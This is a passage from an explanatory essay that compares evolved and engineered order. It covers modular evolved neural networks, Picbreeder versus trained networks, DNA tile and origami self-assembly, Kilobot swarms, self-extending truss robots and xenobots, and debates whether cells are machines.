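| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

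The last two rows include only networks that were already perfect at the first task, so the faster adaptation wasn't due to a better starting score.

To find out why selecting for performance alone did not produce modules, the researchers searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection penalty and modularity. Networks that performed perfectly ranged from tangled to highly modular, so selection for performance did not favour the modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection penalty were modular, so including that penalty in selection pushed the search towards them.

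Two controls support this explanation. Replacing the connection cost with a random number as each network's second score did not produce the same improvement. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not produce modular networks. Clune and colleagues also tried changing the goal during evolution on the same task. At the best rate of change, this produced about as much modularity as connection costs did with a fixed goal, and combining the two methods produced more than either alone. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that connection costs also led evolution to arrange modules in a hierarchy, as engineers do.

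The more modular networks in these experiments also performed slightly better, so making a network readable need not make it perform worse. But the retina task was chosen because it divides cleanly in two, and even when connections were penalized, 44% of runs did not separate the two sides. Anyone can predict what any of the networks will do, modular or not, by running all 256 patterns through it.

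Connection costs also increased modularity on the task of determining whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which has no natural division. A network for this task can therefore have distinct modules that do not correspond to separate subtasks.

### Two ways to draw a skull

A much-discussed 2025 paper compares evolved neural networks with trained ones. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between neurons has a strength called a weight. Engineers usually train these networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to all the weights to reduce the network's error.

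The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and received mutated offspring to choose from. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue from. The site set no target. Each image came from its own small network, which calculated every pixel's colour from the pixel's position and its distance from the centre.

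In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took three Picbreeder networks, which drew a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and converted each into an equivalent network with regular layers. For each one, they then took a second network with the same layers but random weights and trained it to draw the same picture, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The two networks' pictures were almost identical.

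They compared the insides of the networks in two ways. First, they drew each neuron's activity across all the pixels as an image. In the evolved skull network, these images were mostly symmetrical from the early layers onwards, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, they were irregular patchworks, and left-right symmetry appeared only at the output. Second, they changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in no recognisable pattern.

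Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate mechanisms do a job that one could do, such as drawing the two sides of the skull, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. They call the ideal a "unified factored representation", in which a network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

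The trained network might be just as orderly in some other description, for example if a meaningful feature corresponded to a combination of neurons. The researchers recalculated the activity in terms of its main directions of variation, which made the trained skull look only slightly more organised. They also changed random combinations of weights instead of single ones, and the difference between the networks remained. These results make a hidden order less likely, but the researchers couldn't check every possible description.

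The networks in this comparison differed in their search algorithm, in whether their structure could grow, and in whether the search had a fixed target, so the comparison does not show that the search algorithm caused the difference in order. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Picbreeder's algorithm evolved networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets. Those networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. A larger network is not necessarily more disordered, but the result fits Kashtan and Alon's finding that a fixed goal leads to tangled circuits. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before any image resembled a skull, and later changes built on it.

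Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, suggest that users' choices of pictures on Picbreeder favoured networks in which small changes produced variations they found interesting. If so, changing one weight at a time partly tests the evolved networks for a quality that users had selected for. The evidence for order is also largely visual, and the side-by-side comparison covers only three images, although an earlier study found similar structure in many Picbreeder networks.

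Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same disorder. In their tests GPT-3, an early model, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as though it had no single procedure for adding. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but that doesn't show that its internal structure is better. Inconsistent answers are at best indirect evidence about a model's structure.

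### Whether order needs open-ended evolution

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images instead of people. One of the resulting networks drew a skull, and most changes to its weights altered the picture smoothly, but no single weight controlled a feature such as the mouth or an eye. In this one example, open-ended selection produced a network that was less fractured than the trained one but less neatly organised than the one bred by people.

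*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient descent produced partly orderly networks when the researchers repeatedly removed neurons that closely duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed much clearer symmetry. Three standard methods of removing weights left the same number but produced no comparable order, so sparseness alone was not enough. The number of layers also had to suit the image.

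The score is the fraction of weights in the drawing network that can be changed slightly while an AI model still recognises the object in the picture. A weight with no effect on the picture would count too, which is a clear weakness. The method also failed when one network had to draw three different images, which is a bad sign for applying it to large models.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a training penalty that plays a similar role to Clune's penalty on connections. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the trained network's internal activity, and the trained network is penalised when the reconstruction is poor. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so training favours them. The butterfly network trained this way looks more regular inside. The same penalty helped another network learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap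 around as on a clock face. That network solved problems it had not seen in training after about a twelfth as many steps as an otherwise identical network without the penalty. This result does not measure how readable the network is.

Sheppard and colleagues conclude from these experiments together that open-ended evolution is probably not the only way to produce orderly networks. The 2025 comparison had left open the possibility that it was. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley co-wrote both papers.

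Lehman and Stanley tested whether order in a network has practical benefits. They repeatedly retrained networks on part of the input, first towards a slightly different pattern and then back to the original, and checked how the output changed for the rest. One task was y = |x|, whose slopes on either side of zero differ only in sign. They built a network by hand in which a single weight set both slopes. Retraining it on positive numbers changed the negative side to match, and retraining it back restored both sides. Ordinary trained networks lost accuracy on the negative side. Picbreeder networks showed a similar advantage with images. The benefit depended on the new pattern fitting the network's existing organisation, and a change that fitted could still break that organisation if it was too large.

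### Modules without an explanation

Clune and colleagues write that modularity makes evolved networks easier to understand. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their experiments measured wiring, performance and adaptation.

A conventional microprocessor shows why the step needs testing. Engineers design such a chip as a hierarchy of modules and understand it at every level. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, as if it were an unfamiliar organism and analyzed it with popular methods from neuroscience. They had its complete wiring diagram and could simulate every transistor while it ran three video games.

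In one experiment, the researchers disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were essential to one game but not to the others, even though they belong to general-purpose parts such as adders and registers, which different programs use in different ways. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might wrongly conclude that those parts were specialised for that game. Other methods also found real patterns in the chip's activity, but did not reveal the hierarchy by which it processes information.

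The study shows a weakness in those methods, since engineers can read the chip. They know what an adder or a register does and can look for one. Clune's group had a similar advantage with the retina networks, because they knew the two sub-questions in advance and could check whether a node computed the answer to one of them. For a network evolved on a problem that nobody knows how to divide, modules would reduce the number of interactions to examine, but someone would still have to work out what each module does.

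A direct test would be to give people modular and tangled networks that perform equally well and ask them to predict the effect of cutting a particular connection. If they did no better with the modular ones, a high Q would be a poor guide to readability.

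## Self-assembly designed in advance: DNA tiles and robot swarms, 1998 to 2026

Engineers who design self-assembling systems know far more about the result than Clune's group knew about its evolved networks, because they choose every part and every rule by which parts join. They can therefore often predict the finished structure and explain how it forms. Their predictions become less reliable when the rules carry out a long computation, or when real parts don't join as the rules specify.

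### Square tiles that compute

In 1998 the computer scientist Erik Winfree proposed the abstract Tile Assembly Model, which theorists still use. Its parts are square tiles that cannot rotate. Each side has a glue with a label and a strength, and two sides stick together only if their labels and strengths match. *The Rhythm of the Tiles* (2026) defines a system in this model by a finite set of tile types with an unlimited supply of each, a seed from which growth starts, and a whole number called the temperature. A tile can join the structure wherever the strengths of its matching glues add up to at least the temperature, and growth ends when no more tiles can join.

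At temperature 2, two matching glues of strength 1 hold a tile in place, but one does not. Whether a tile fits can then depend on two neighbours, so a tile can act as a logic gate. Rothemund, Papadakis and Winfree (2004), in *Algorithmic Self-Assembly of DNA Sierpinski Triangles*, used four tiles that compute XOR. Each tile stands on one corner, with its two lower sides matching the inputs and its two upper sides both carrying the output. Every glue has strength 1.

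| Tile | Lower left | Lower right | Both upper sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the seed is a row of 0s with a single 1 in it. Each new tile sits above the gap between two neighbours in the row below. Just to the left of the 1, the glues below are 0 and 1, so only the 01 tile fits, and just to the right only the 10 tile fits. Both output 1, so the first new row contains 11. In the next row, the 11 tile fits in the middle and outputs 0, and the tiles on either side of it output 1, giving 101. The rows after that contain 1111 and 10001. As the rows pile up, the 1s form a Sierpinski triangle, which has triangular holes of many sizes.

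Tiles in a liquid arrive at random, so one side of the structure may grow faster than the other. This doesn't affect the pattern, because no tile can attach until both tiles below it are in place, and only one type matches any given pair. At temperature 1, a single matching glue would be enough to hold a tile, so either the 00 or the 01 tile could attach to a 0 on its lower left, and the pattern would depend on which arrived first.

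These tiles draw the same pattern as rule 90, so anyone can write down certain distant rows without working through the earlier ones.

### Tile sets that no general method can predict

Other tile sets can run any computer program, given enough tiles and space, because they can simulate a Turing machine. This simple theoretical computer has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and rewrites one symbol at a time while changing its internal state. Each row of tiles represents the tape at one step. The glue above the head's position encodes the current symbol and state and has strength 2, so the matching tile can attach on its own. This tile has the new symbol on its upper side and the new state on its left or right side, depending on which way the head moves. The neighbouring tile on that side receives the state, and the tiles in the rest of the row copy the symbols below them.

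Designers therefore face the halting problem here as well. If they provide no tile for the state in which the program stops, the structure stops growing exactly when the program does. No method can tell for every tile set whether growth will stop, because that method would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

No general method can answer two more questions, for the same reason. One is whether a certain type of tile will ever attach, because a designer can add a tile that fits only where the program stops. The other is whether a tile set always produces the same structure. If two different tiles fit at the stopping point, which one attaches is random, so the tile set always produces the same structure only if the program never stops.

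Theorists have looked for the simplest conditions that allow universal computation. *Efficient Squares and Turing Universality at Temperature 1* (2011) shows that even temperature 1 is enough if one glue repels instead of attracting. *The Rhythm of the Tiles* continues this search in low-temperature systems whose tiles attach in synchrony.

As with programs, people can still predict many particular tile sets, and designers tend to choose ones whose behaviour they already understand.

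### DNA origami

DNA is a convenient material for such parts because its four bases pair in a fixed way, A with T and C with G. Two strands bind strongly only if their sequences match, so a short sequence can serve as a glue label.

The most predictable kind of DNA self-assembly does no computing. In *Folding DNA to create nanoscale shapes and patterns*, Rothemund (2006) described a way to fold one long strand of about 7,000 bases into almost any flat shape, using more than 200 short "staple" strands. The designer draws the shape and runs the long strand back and forth to fill it, then gives each staple a sequence that matches separate stretches of the long strand, so that the staple pulls them together.

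One of his shapes was a smiley face about 100 nanometres across, a thousandth of the width of a human hair. The long strand is the genome of a virus. He says on the Rothemund Lab's *DNA origami* page that he chose it because it was cheap and he could buy it. Caltech, where he worked, announced that he had made half a dozen shapes and that each staple could act like a pixel in an image.

People choose and mix the strands, then heat and cool the mixture, and the strands fold on their own. The result is easy to predict because each staple has only one place to bind, regardless of where the others bind. A missing staple usually causes only local damage. However, larger structures need more kinds of staple, whereas four types of XOR tile can extend their pattern indefinitely.

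### How mistakes spread

Rothemund and colleagues made the XOR tiles from DNA too. Each tile had several strands and four loose ends, each five bases long, that acted as glues. *The Emergence of Complexity* describes an earlier experiment that computed XOR along a single line. Each output tile took one input from an input tile and the other from the previous output tile. The input tiles assembled first because their loose ends were longer and bound more strongly.

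In the two-dimensional version, atomic force microscopes, which scan a surface with a fine tip, showed recognisable Sierpinski triangles of 100 to 200 correct tiles. Between 1% and 10% of tiles were wrong.

A second model by Winfree explains these errors. Real tiles attach everywhere, whether they match or not, and the wrong ones usually fall off again:

- A tile arrives at any site at the rate k·e^(−G_mc), where G_mc is larger when tiles are scarcer.
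- A tile with b matching glues leaves at the rate k·e^(−b·G_se), where G_se is the strength of one bond and falls as the liquid gets warmer.

Experimenters choose conditions in which G_mc lies between G_se and 2·G_se, so a tile with one match leaves faster than it arrives, and a tile with two matches leaves more slowly than it arrives. At a G_se of 8.5, which corresponds to about 42 °C, a tile with one match leaves roughly 4,900 (e^8.5) times as fast as a tile with two. An error becomes permanent if other tiles lock the wrong tile in before it leaves. Slower growth gives the wrong tile more time to leave, but in this model the error rate reaches zero only when growth stops.

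The model predicted error rates of 0.1% to 1% under realistic conditions, about a tenth of those seen in the experiments. Simulations suggested that small departures from ideal conditions have a large effect. When Rothemund and colleagues doubled the concentration of the two tiles that output 0 and let the seed row form slowly, triangles often broke off at their corners.

A wrong tile does more damage here than a missing staple does in origami, because later tiles use its output as their input. In the XOR pattern, each mistake starts another triangle that overlaps the first. Even if every tile follows the XOR rule, a crystal that starts to grow without a seed can look nothing like a Sierpinski triangle.

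If each tile goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that n tiles are all correct is (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 tiles this gives:

| Errors per tile | Chance of a perfect structure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 4 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 37% |
| 1 in 3,000 | about 72% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 90% |

Error rates in living cells are at least as low as in the last row. Gershenfeld (2019), in *Morphogenesis for the Design of Design*, gives an error rate of about one in 10,000 for ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins. DNA replication, which includes an extra correction step, has an error rate of about one in 100 million.

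### Proofreading, and 355 tiles for trillions of circuits

Tile designers have their own correction method, called proofreading, which replaces each tile with a two-by-two block of tiles. The glues inside a block occur nowhere else, and each outer side has two glues that carry the same bit.

Suppose a 0 arrives from the left and a 1 from below, and a tile from the block for 0 and 0 attaches by mistake. Its left glue matches, but its lower glue does not. The next tile to the right in that block also needs a 0 from below, but the glue there is also a 1. Completing the block would require a second mismatch, so growth stalls and the wrong tile will probably fall off. If each mismatch had a 1% chance and the two were independent, both would occur only once in 10,000 attempts. Real mismatches need not be independent, and the method needs four times as many tiles.

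*Diverse and robust molecular algorithms using reprogrammable DNA self-assembly* (Woods, Doty and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of 355 DNA tiles that uses proofreading. People can reprogram the set by choosing which tiles to put in the test tube. The tiles grow into a tube from a piece of DNA origami that carries six input bits. Each layer of the tube runs the six bits through seven logic gates and passes the result to the next layer. Five of the gates have two inputs and 256 possible functions each, and the two at the edges have four each. That makes 2^44 possible circuits, or about 18 trillion, and each uses roughly 100 of the tiles.

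In the sorting circuit, each gate compares two neighbouring bits and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, so after a few layers all the 1s are at one end. The input 000101 becomes 110000 and stays that way. The group built 21 circuits in all. Others recognised multiples of 3, counted to 63, and turned a biased random choice into a fair one.

Six bits have only 64 possible values, so any of these circuits that makes no random choices must start repeating within 64 layers. The undecidable questions about arbitrary tile sets therefore don't arise.

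Fewer than one tile in 3,000 was wrong, so by the calculation above a 1,000-tile structure would be perfect at least 72% of the time. That figure applies only to tubes that grow, and 63.3% of the 1,299 seeds examined in the sorting experiment had grown little or no tube.

Like chip designers, Woods and colleagues worked through a hierarchy of levels, from circuits through abstract tiles, proofreading tiles and strands to DNA sequences, but the lowest level still caused problems. To make the 1s visible under the microscope, they attached a small molecule, biotin, to the tiles that represented them. The biotin appeared to weaken the tiles' bonds, so the best growing temperature depended on the data. They fixed this by giving the labelled tiles sequences that would have bound more strongly without the biotin. They also tried to use fewer tiles by repeating the same ones in different rows of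 the tube, which the logic allowed, but this did not work.

After the researchers mixed the strands and cooled them to just under 51 °C, the tubes grew and computed unaided for a day or two. The researchers then added strands that opened the tubes and stopped further growth, so they could read the results. In the Kavli Foundation's *Computer Scientists Create Reprogrammable Molecular Computing System*, Winfree calls the results "rudimentary computations" and says people should not expect them to replace silicon chips.

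### A mixture that classifies pictures

Evans, O'Brien and colleagues (2022), in *Pattern recognition in the nucleation kinetics of non-equilibrium self-assembly*, used a mixture of 917 types of DNA tile that can form three shapes, which look like the letters H, A and M. Of these types, 371 belong to more than one shape and have different neighbours in each. Which shape forms depends on the tiles' concentrations, so the mixture can be used to classify patterns of concentration.

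This works because nucleation, the first stage of assembly, is difficult. Small clusters of tiles usually fall apart, and only a cluster that reaches a critical size keeps growing. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, a cluster forms at a rate proportional to the product of its tiles' concentrations. Doubling the concentrations of ten tiles in one critical cluster therefore makes it form 2^10, or about 1,000, times as often. If the same ten tiles are scattered across another shape, so that each critical cluster there contains at most one of them, each cluster's rate at most doubles. The first shape to form also uses up tiles that the other two need.

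To classify a picture, the researchers matched each of its 900 pixels to a tile type and added more of that tile for brighter pixels. They wanted the same matches to work for all 18 pictures, six for each shape. The pictures in a group had nothing visual in common. The H group included a horse and the scientists Hodgkin and Hopfield.

The matching came from a computer search rather than a designer. The search began with a random matching, made random changes and kept those that improved the score, which depended mainly on simulated nucleation rates. This is close to an evolutionary algorithm with a single candidate. The tiles came from another search, which started with 1,456 types and repeatedly merged pairs from different shapes, accepting a merger only if the whole set still passed two proofreading rules. One rule was that only the correct tile may attach to a correct partial structure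 by two or more bonds. The researchers therefore restricted the search to tile sets with the kind of error protection they wanted, much as Vašíček and Sekanina restricted theirs to circuits with the right outputs.

In the laboratory, each picture took 150 hours of slow cooling. All 18 pictures produced more of the correct shape than of either other shape, and for 13 of them the correct shape made up more than 80% of the result. The mixture also correctly classified pictures with random speckles and all but one of the partly covered pictures, but only three of six digits in unfamiliar handwriting.

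Evans and colleagues could explain the general mechanism well, but their predictions were less reliable. Before the picture experiments, they tested 37 simple patterns, each with a small patch of concentrated tiles somewhere in one shape. About half worked well. The others either failed to favour the right shape or grew poorly, and the researchers couldn't determine why, so they made the search prefer places that had worked in these tests. The success with pictures therefore depended on trial and error as well as the theory.

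They also point out that DNA structures with only a few kinds of component can take years to refine, whereas origami and similar structures with hundreds or thousands of kinds usually work on the first try, even with impure strands. Using more kinds of component therefore doesn't necessarily make a structure harder to control.

### A thousand robots and a picture

In 2014, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard University reported that they had built a swarm of 1,024 small robots, called Kilobots, that could arrange itself into shapes by following fixed local rules. Each Kilobot is about 3 cm wide and uses vibration motors to slide. It exchanges infrared messages with robots up to 10 cm away and estimates their distance from the signal strength, but it can't detect their direction.

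Every robot has the same program and a picture of the target shape. The robots start in a tightly packed crowd, and assembly proceeds as follows:

1. A person places four seed robots beside the crowd to mark the position and orientation of the shape.
2. The seeds send out a number that increases by one each time a robot passes it on. Each robot thus gets a rough measure of its distance from the seeds.
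3. Robots on the outside of the crowd, which they can detect by comparing numbers with their neighbours, set off at random times and follow the edge round to the seeds.
4. A moving robot calculates its coordinates once it can measure its distance from at least three stationary robots that have coordinates and are not in a straight line.
5. Inside the shape, the robot keeps following the edge until it is about to leave the shape or comes close to a stationary robot with the same number. It then stops for good, and others can use it as a reference point.

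The designers proved that, with some restrictions, this program forms any shape without holes. The proof assumes ideal robots. Real ones have poor motors, misjudge distances and lose messages, and among a thousand robots running for hours, some will break down or get pushed out of place. One immobile robot could block all the robots behind it. In the Harvard press release *Autonomous robots* (2014), Nagpal says that "a simulation can only go so far" and that tests on real robots helped the group learn to recognise and prevent failures at this scale.

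The group's main remedy was to have robots check one another. A robot cannot tell from its own sensors that it is stuck, but it can infer this if its distance from its neighbours isn't changing when it should be. It can then restart its motors or signal the others to go round it. If somebody bumps a stationary robot, the distances change when they shouldn't, and the robot recalculates its position. DNA proofreading gives wrong tiles time to fall off before others lock them in, whereas a Kilobot can correct some errors after they happen.

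The full swarm formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours. Smaller groups completed another 11 trials. After the seeds were in place, nobody recharged, reprogrammed or moved a robot in any trial. The researchers measured the error by comparing each robot's calculated position with its true position on camera. The shapes were accurate, though some were visibly warped because individual errors had built up.

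When about 100 robots made the same rectangle ten times, the accuracy was similar each time but the robots packed differently. The designers could predict the shape but not where each robot would end up, and for this task only the shape mattered. They also saw behaviour that idealised models of swarms do not predict, such as traffic jams behind slow robots. Passing robots also knocked into the waiting crowd, which left sharp corners that caused more collisions.

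People chose what the robots built. According to National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, Rubenstein hoped that robots would one day respond to a stretch of water by forming a bridge, as fire ants do, without anyone giving them a picture of one. He said roboticists did not really understand how to do this.

### Robots that add parts to themselves

*Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent project in which robots can grow, but with much less autonomy. They are built from Truss Links, motorised bars that extend from 28 to 43 cm and have a magnet at each end. The magnets turn freely, so two bars can join at many angles without precise aim. Gershenfeld makes a similar point about Lego, whose bricks align themselves more accurately than a child's hand can place them. In 2019 his laboratory at MIT was working on a machine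 that would build copies of itself from about 20 kinds of standard part, close to what von Neumann had imagined.

The Columbia University team started with six separate bars. Three formed a triangle and three formed a star, and the two shapes joined into a flat shape like a diamond with a tail. It crawled off a ledge, leaned on an obstacle and folded up into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick. This made the robot over 66% faster down a slope, though its speed varied much more. In another experiment, a robot dropped a bar that had lost power and replaced it with one it found nearby.

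Columbia Engineering quotes Philippe Wyder, the lead author, as saying that "True autonomy" requires robots to sustain themselves physically as well as think for themselves. These robots did not think for themselves, because a person controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a preprogrammed movement. The team's definition of robot metabolism allows this, since it rules out physical help from other kinds of machine but does not specify who makes the decisions.

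Human control was also difficult. The team made 37 attempts while adjusting the obstacle and the carpet and learning to steer. After the final adjustment, they needed six more tries to fold the first tetrahedron. When an existing robot helped by lifting the flat pieces from above, three of the last ten attempts succeeded.

To estimate what the bars might do without an operator, the team simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, with the bars moving at random. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of the runs, partly because the bars started in favourable positions, but no tetrahedron appeared. Wyder and colleagues argue that longer runs, or more of them, would eventually have produced one, since their operator had managed it, and that the bars could therefore grow on their own even by moving at random. That may be true, but the operator's success shows only that a tetrahedron is possible.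 Because none appeared in 2,000 runs, the chance of getting one in a single run is probably below about 0.15%, and it could be far lower.

The team plans to replace the operator with software that uses search and machine learning to find useful shapes and ways to move them. The team's current simulator is too slow to train this software.

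## Robots made of living cells, and the dispute over what a machine is

A DNA tile that has attached in the right place stays there, and a finished piece of DNA origami needs no energy to keep its shape. Much of a living cell, by contrast, lasts only while the cell supplies energy. One example is the spindle, a bundle of protein fibres that separates the chromosomes when a cell divides. It looks solid in a microscope image, but its fibres constantly grow and shrink. In *Is the cell really a machine?* (2019), the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson calls the order in DNA tiles self-assembly and the order in the spindle self-organisation. He argues that cells depend so heavily on self-organisation that they are not machines.

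Researchers have since built small moving robots entirely out of living cells. If Nicholson is right, either these robots are not machines or the meaning of "machine" has changed. This choice matters for the claim that machines now go beyond engineering, because a wide enough definition of "machine" could make the claim true without any new discovery.

### Four properties that cells lack

According to Nicholson, biologists who call the cell a machine rely on four properties of machines:

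- A parts list and a blueprint are enough for someone who has never seen the machine to build any number of nearly identical copies.
- The machine's operation is tightly constrained, so people can predict and control it.
- It is efficient, because it follows exactly the same steps in every cycle.
- People can stop it and examine its parts without damaging its structure.

He argues that cells have none of them. Genes specify the sequences of proteins, but no gene specifies where everything in the cell should go. That depends on how the proteins interact with existing structures. Many proteins don't have a fixed shape that a blueprint could show. By one estimate for mammals, about half of all proteins contain a disordered stretch of more than 30 amino acids, and as many as a quarter are disordered throughout. Proteins also do more than one job. The enzyme methane monooxygenase, for example,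 acts on 150 substances besides methane.

Motor proteins, which carry cargo along fibres inside the cell, look like the best evidence for the machine view. Animations show them walking on two legs, and each step is driven by a molecule of the cell's fuel, ATP. But random collisions with surrounding molecules constantly buffet these proteins, and ATP supplies only about ten times as much energy as the collisions do. Nicholson favours another model, the Brownian ratchet, in which the protein alternates between two states:

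1. In one state it slides freely along the fibre, and collisions knock it left and right equally often.
2. ATP switches it to the other state, in which its energy varies along the fibre like the teeth of a saw. The teeth are lopsided, so collisions mostly move it to the right, where it settles in the nearest low point.
3. It switches back, and the cycle repeats.

In this model the collisions provide the motion and the fuel only biases it. The model would explain why myosin, another motor protein, moves anywhere between 5 and 30 nanometres for each molecule of ATP. Nicholson acknowledges that biologists have not settled the question, and that many motors may combine the two mechanisms.

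His evidence on gene expression bears most directly on prediction. When biologists add a chemical that switches on a gene, the gene's total output rises smoothly with the dose. Measurements of single cells suggest that each cell is either fully on or off, and that a higher dose only raises the chance that it is on. Biologists had long assumed that every cell increased its output gradually. Suppose a dose gives each of 1,000 genetically identical cells a 40% chance of switching on. If the cells respond independently, between about 370 and 430 will switch on in roughly 95% of trials, but nobody can predict whether a particular cell will.

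Nicholson himself describes cells as collectively predictable, so his evidence counts against predicting each cell but not against coarser predictions about a whole tissue. He also says his argument covers a very large number of cellular structures and processes, but not all of them. Virus shells, for example, do self-assemble, and many enzymes need a definite shape.

### Whose purposes a machine serves

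In an earlier paper, *Organisms*, Nicholson (2013) argues instead that the main difference between machines and organisms is whose ends they serve. A machine works for its maker or user, whereas an organism works to keep itself in existence. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, while the pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner work, which benefits its owner.

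Nicholson connects this to the way organisms produce and maintain their own parts. A machine's parts come first and determine the size of the whole, whereas a newt's body as a whole can determine the size and number of its parts. In the 1940s, biologists bred newt embryos with five sets of chromosomes instead of the usual two, which made their cells larger, but the embryos grew fewer of them. A cross-section of the kidney duct had one to three cells instead of three to five, but the duct was the usual size and thickness.

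Norbert Wiener and two colleagues argued in 1943 that a torpedo which steers towards its target has a purpose in the same sense as an animal, because it behaves in the same way. Nicholson replies that similar behaviour can have different causes. In the eighteenth century Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that ate grain and appeared to digest it. An inspection after his death showed that someone had loaded the duck with fake excrement before each performance. A torpedo also continues to exist when it is switched off, unlike an organism, which falls apart when it stops maintaining itself.

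This argument does not depend on a system's origin. Nicholson accepts that if biologists ever built a living system from scratch, and it then maintained and repaired itself, it would act on its own behalf.

### Evolved in simulation, cut from frog cells

Xenobots are a partial test of that case, because people design their shape but not their cells. They take their name from the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, made them in six stages:

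1. The researchers chose a goal, such as moving as far as possible, and two kinds of simulated building block. One kind was passive, like skin, and the other contracted twice a second, like heart muscle.
2. An evolutionary algorithm decided how many blocks to use and where to put each kind. For movement, it scored designs by how far they travelled in ten seconds. The researchers ran it 100 times from different random starting populations and kept the best design from each run.
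3. They tested whether the designs still moved well when the timing of the contractions varied at random.
4. They removed designs that were hard to build. Clusters of frog cells tend to close small gaps, for example, so a design with a narrow notch would lose it. They also favoured designs with plenty of passive tissue, which could later hold a payload.
5. They took stem cells from frog embryos, let them clump together, and carved the clump by hand with forceps and a hot wire 13 micrometres thick. To add muscle, they embedded cells that would develop into heart muscle.
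6. They watched the result move in a dish, compared it with the simulation, and turned the differences into constraints for the next round of evolution.

The last stage mattered because the first designs did not work outside the simulation. The algorithm could tune the timing of the muscles, and it evolved designs that bounded along. These were completely off the ground for an average of 47% of each stride, whereas real xenobots never left the bottom of the dish.

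For the main test, the researchers built six xenobots of the same design and filmed them in 27 ten-minute trials. They had blocked the growth of cilia, tiny beating hairs that would have helped the xenobots swim, so any movement had to come from the muscle. The xenobots moved in the direction that the simulation predicted. When the researchers turned the design upside down, it travelled significantly less far in both 25 simulated trials and 22 real ones, which is good evidence that the evolved shape caused the movement. However, these results cover only one design, and they confirm the direction of travel and the effect of turning it over, but not the exact path.

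Evidence for the more ambitious goals is weaker. The algorithm evolved designs that carried objects in a pouch, but only in simulation. The researchers did build a xenobot with a hole through its middle, but it had no muscle.

The cells also did useful things that nobody had designed. In the simulation, the heart cells beat with random timing, but the real cells synchronised their beats, which helped the xenobots move. The xenobots also closed cuts in their own tissue and lived for days or weeks without extra food. Other unplanned behaviour appeared in the simulation first. Simulated xenobots pushed loose particles into piles although no one had selected them for it, and real ones did the same. In both the simulation and reality, pairs sometimes collided, stuck together and circled each other before separating.

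The researchers could explain how a xenobot moves in terms of its muscle and shape, and predict roughly where it would go, without fully knowing how its cells coordinate. Human designers would have struggled to choose the shape themselves. *Biological Robots*, a 2023 overview of the field, calls the design of such systems extremely unintuitive and says that people must drastically narrow the options before they can cope with it.

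Nicholson wrote both papers before xenobots were announced, but a footnote in the earlier one suggests how he might classify them. He writes that when people breed animals for their own ends, they add functions the animals would not have in nature. Similarly, a xenobot's cells keep themselves alive, while its carved shape serves the experimenters.

### Clusters that make more clusters

In 2020 the team treated reproduction as something they might add later, perhaps through splitting, as in flatworms. In 2021 the same four researchers reported a different method of reproduction. This time they let the cilia grow, so that balls of about 3,000 frog cells could swim, and put them in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. The swimmers pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimmers. If the researchers added more loose cells, some of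 the new swimmers made piles of their own.

The series ended after two rounds at most. The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to search in simulation for parent shapes that would keep it going longer. The search produced a C shape, and real clusters carved into that shape extended the series to as many as four rounds.

The 2020 work had already shown that xenobots gather loose material. It was surprising that they could reproduce by gathering living cells, which stick together and develop without further help. Choosing the C shape was more like ordinary engineering, since the team set a goal, searched for a shape and tested it in a dish.

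This is a narrow kind of replication. The parents do not make the cells, which people take from frog embryos and put in the dish. The parents also do not pass on their shape. A person carves the C, and the offspring are roughly round, so improvements in shape cannot build up over generations the way they could in von Neumann's machine. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes assembly from ready-made parts as the simplest form of self-replication. Its examples include interlocking wooden blocks that join into a chain when someone shakes them.

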